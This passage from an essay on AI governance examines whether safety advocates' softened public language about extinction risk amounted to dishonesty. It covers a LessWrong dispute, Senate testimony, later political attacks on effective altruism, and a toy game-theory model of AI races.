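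The most popular reply was that people don't usually call this lying. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, and is dishonest only if they deny wanting $20. Another commenter, who worked in animal advocacy, thought that Leahy and Gabe had in effect ruled out compromise, and that no social movement could do without it. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the pair, recounts the objection that a court oath has to add "the whole truth" because leaving things out isn't lying. But the oath is a bad example for the objectors, because courts demand the whole truth to stop witnesses from misleading a jury with true statements.

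A stronger objection is that Leahy and Gabe assumed the people they accused shared their view, and many may not have. Paul Christiano, whom they singled out for his silence, replied that he had never hidden his opinions. He had often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, usually adding that it looked costly and politically difficult. A LessWrong user who had worked in Washington for about a year and a half reported that people there tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5% and 10%, compared with 30% or more on the forum. Some of the mild language in Washington was probably sincere. One commenter worried that the campaign would lead people to treat honest disagreement as evidence of dishonesty.

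Leahy and Gabe were also awkward people to make the case. According to Habryka, Gabe had pressed LessWrong a few months earlier to delete comments critical of OpenAI, arguing that they made diplomacy with the company harder. LessWrong refused. The other participant in the dialogue, a former Conjecture employee who writes as OliviaJ, had heard a somewhat different account at Conjecture, but also thought the company often knowingly misled people by omission. None of this refutes the argument about lying, but if Habryka's account is right, even people who despised tactical silence had found it useful. The campaign may also have discouraged candour. The commenter from OpenAI admitted hesitating to state a belief in public after picturing Conjecture putting the quotation on the side of a truck.

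OliviaJ's complaint about bland talk of promise and risk is more convincing than the essay because it doesn't depend on calling anyone a liar. OliviaJ doubted that officials who repeated such talk in press releases took even a 10% chance of catastrophe seriously. The grant evaluator had noticed a similar habit in advocates who based their arguments on AI-designed biological weapons, although they worried more about AI taking over.

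Company heads did this too. On 16 May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman, who was under oath, that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. After another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not given his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed the statement that named extinction as a risk. Jason Matheny's "I don't know" to a senator that March looks better in context, since he then recommended outside audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go.

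Mild language therefore does some harm, but less than Leahy and Gabe claimed, and much of that harm comes from the worry about credibility. One commenter argued that climate scientists helped when they said publicly that the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy did harm. By that standard, an adviser should give officials an honest account of the danger but need not declare support for a halt.

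### The silences OliviaJ would accept

During the dialogue OliviaJ listed the things governance people did and judged each one.

| Practice | OliviaJ's judgement | Worry it mostly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Saying there is "some chance" of catastrophe when one thinks it overwhelmingly likely | Dislikes it | Credibility |
| Playing down one's links to effective altruism | Dislikes it | Credibility |
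| Asking everyone to avoid journalists, for fear of poisoning the well | Dislikes it | Credibility |
| Asking everyone to keep quiet so that governments don't speed up AI | Unsure, leans towards approving | Race |
| Not volunteering one's links, and asking others not to mention them | Depends | Credibility |
| Leaving extinction out of a meeting where it would take too long to explain | Unsure, leans towards accepting | Credibility, or lack of time |

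OliviaJ gave no reason for treating the race worry more kindly, but there is a decent one. A warning that starts a race harms everybody, while one that sounds silly harms the speaker and a few colleagues. Keeping quiet to protect the world is therefore easier to excuse than keeping quiet to protect a reputation, even a reputation the person means to use well.

That excuse covers people who never raised AGI, but not people who told officials that AI is powerful and then played down the risk of losing control of it. Those who toned down the danger to seem sensible may have made a race a little more likely.

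### Hidden ties

Habryka's gravest prediction was a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction" in America and Britain once people noticed how many officials and advisers came from one intense social group. He thought outsiders who couldn't tell who belonged to it would have no option but paranoia. He also thought secrecy hid the damage it did, so if the strategy failed, it would probably fail suddenly.

OliviaJ tried to list what people held against effective altruists: the FTX fraud, close ties to AI companies, membership of a wealthy coastal elite, service to billionaires' interests, and odd beliefs about the far future. OliviaJ thought the critics were partly right on most of these points but overlooked effective altruists' serious thinking and good work. Habryka thought being misjudged did not justify hiding.

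After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, one reader called Habryka's prediction "increasingly prescient", and others wondered whether board members close to effective altruism had acted on the movement's behalf. Somebody replied that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had no ties to the movement, might have persuaded them with specific concerns. Even insiders couldn't easily tell whether there had been a plot, and Habryka had warned about this kind of suspicion.

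Politicians took longer. Late in 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether GovAI, which is British, should have registered as a foreign agent. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), Cruz objected to GovAI's lobbying, its official comments and a conference it had co-hosted in San Francisco. On 21 July 2026 Representative Lance Gooden wrote to the department with a similar request about "foreign-linked organizations and advocacy networks" (Rep. Lance Gooden's office, 2026).

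That September, Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that leading voices in the administration had turned on effective altruism itself. Two days later, Gold (2026) described in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* how officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy. For Fox News, Mizell (2026) relayed in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* the accusation that Moskovitz, who backs Coefficient Giving, was fuelling a coordinated campaign of "doomerism". By the end of the month, Trump's allies had singled out Amodei as its face, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*.

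Several of the charges, including those about the billionaire's interests and the ties to AI companies, match OliviaJ's list from three years before. In October, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) attacked the movement from the left in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that it had given Silicon Valley's rich a justification for oligarchy. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) mentions accusations of cult-like behaviour.

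This looks like the reaction Habryka feared, but it is weak evidence for his explanation of it. If exposing hidden ties had triggered the reaction, it should have come in 2023, when Politico wrote about the network, but OliviaJ saw very little effect on anyone's work then. Open Philanthropy had published its grants for years, and Cruz complained about things GovAI had done in the open. By 2026, advocates had become loud and Congress was considering laws. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports critics' view that the attacks were a distraction from growing public concern about AI. If they are right, the movement was attacked for speaking up, roughly as the cautious people had predicted.

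Secrecy still made the groups easier to attack. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) put "independent" in quotation marks, and *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), a hostile investigation for a conservative student paper, called the effort premeditated. Neither word would have much force if the groups had always disclosed their friends and funders. This damage, like the concealment itself, is attributable to the worry about credibility.

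### Who explained AGI first

The last charge is that cautious people left AGI to companies and hawks, who described it to officials as a prize. Flynn's anonymous critic predicted something like this in 2017, and *Situational Awareness* is the obvious example. Researchers did engage with the companies, though. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI do what people want, played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade and helped the three leading AGI companies in the name of safety. The field gave its people and ideas to the companies, which then did much of the talking to governments.

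What officials heard first matters because it affects which game they think they are playing. Grace made this point with a toy model. Two countries each have ten units of wealth, and either can pay one unit to build a weapon. If only one builds, it takes everything the other has. She then supposed that if one or both build, there is a 50% chance that both countries' wealth is destroyed. The table shows one country's average result.

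| Choice | No danger, rival builds | No danger, rival holds back | 50% danger, rival builds | 50% danger, rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 | +9 | −6 | −1 |
| Hold back | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

If AGI posed no danger, a country would do better to build it whatever its rival did. Given the danger, each country does best by copying the other, so two countries that are both holding back have no reason to start building. An official who has heard only about the benefits of AGI considers only the first case, shown in the left half of the table.

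By the same arithmetic, the danger has to pass 45% before holding back can work, which would make most warnings useless. But Grace chose the numbers for illustration, and in her game extinction is no worse for a country than being robbed. If a country loses 100 units by being destroyed, instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 8%. So it matters a great deal whether an adviser conveys how bad the outcome would be, which the bland talk OliviaJ criticised fails to do.

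Grace also questioned the habit of treating outsiders as unreachable. People kept asking what "we" could do, meaning the AI safety community or the United States, and dropped any plan that would strain relations with the AI companies. She thought somebody outside the community could carry out such a plan, and that China could propose a mutual slowdown if America felt unable to. She had just written to about a thousand machine-learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred replied. Strangers seemed to understand the danger easily, including a make-up artist who ranted to her about it at length.

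Andrew Critch, who had left MIRI for academia in about 2017, commented that he had been saying this for years and that on LessWrong it felt "fraught to even suggest". Another reader called that unfair, because the whole field of AI governance rests on the idea that outsiders can understand the risk. Both can be right if people in AI governance believed outsiders could understand the risk but thought it unwise to tell them yet. A later reviewer of Grace's essay remembered a large shift towards slowing AI around the time the essay appeared, but disliked how much of the new advocacy relied on fears about jobs and copyright.

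None of this proves that officials would have believed something different if researchers had spoken up earlier. The American record suggests that quiet advocacy would not have changed their views. Matheny helped lead the group that wrote the government's 2016 AI research plan and later sat on the national commission, which still described AI as a contest.

Britain is the better case for the critics. FHI's staff had appeared before Parliament, the government's 2021 AI strategy linked to Dafoe and Russell's article, and two years later Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The person from FHI also credited Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival, with giving some people at the United Nations a sane picture of the risk. But Britain had no leading British-controlled AGI company, since Google had bought DeepMind, so its ministers had less to gain from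 racing and may have found it easier to be cautious.
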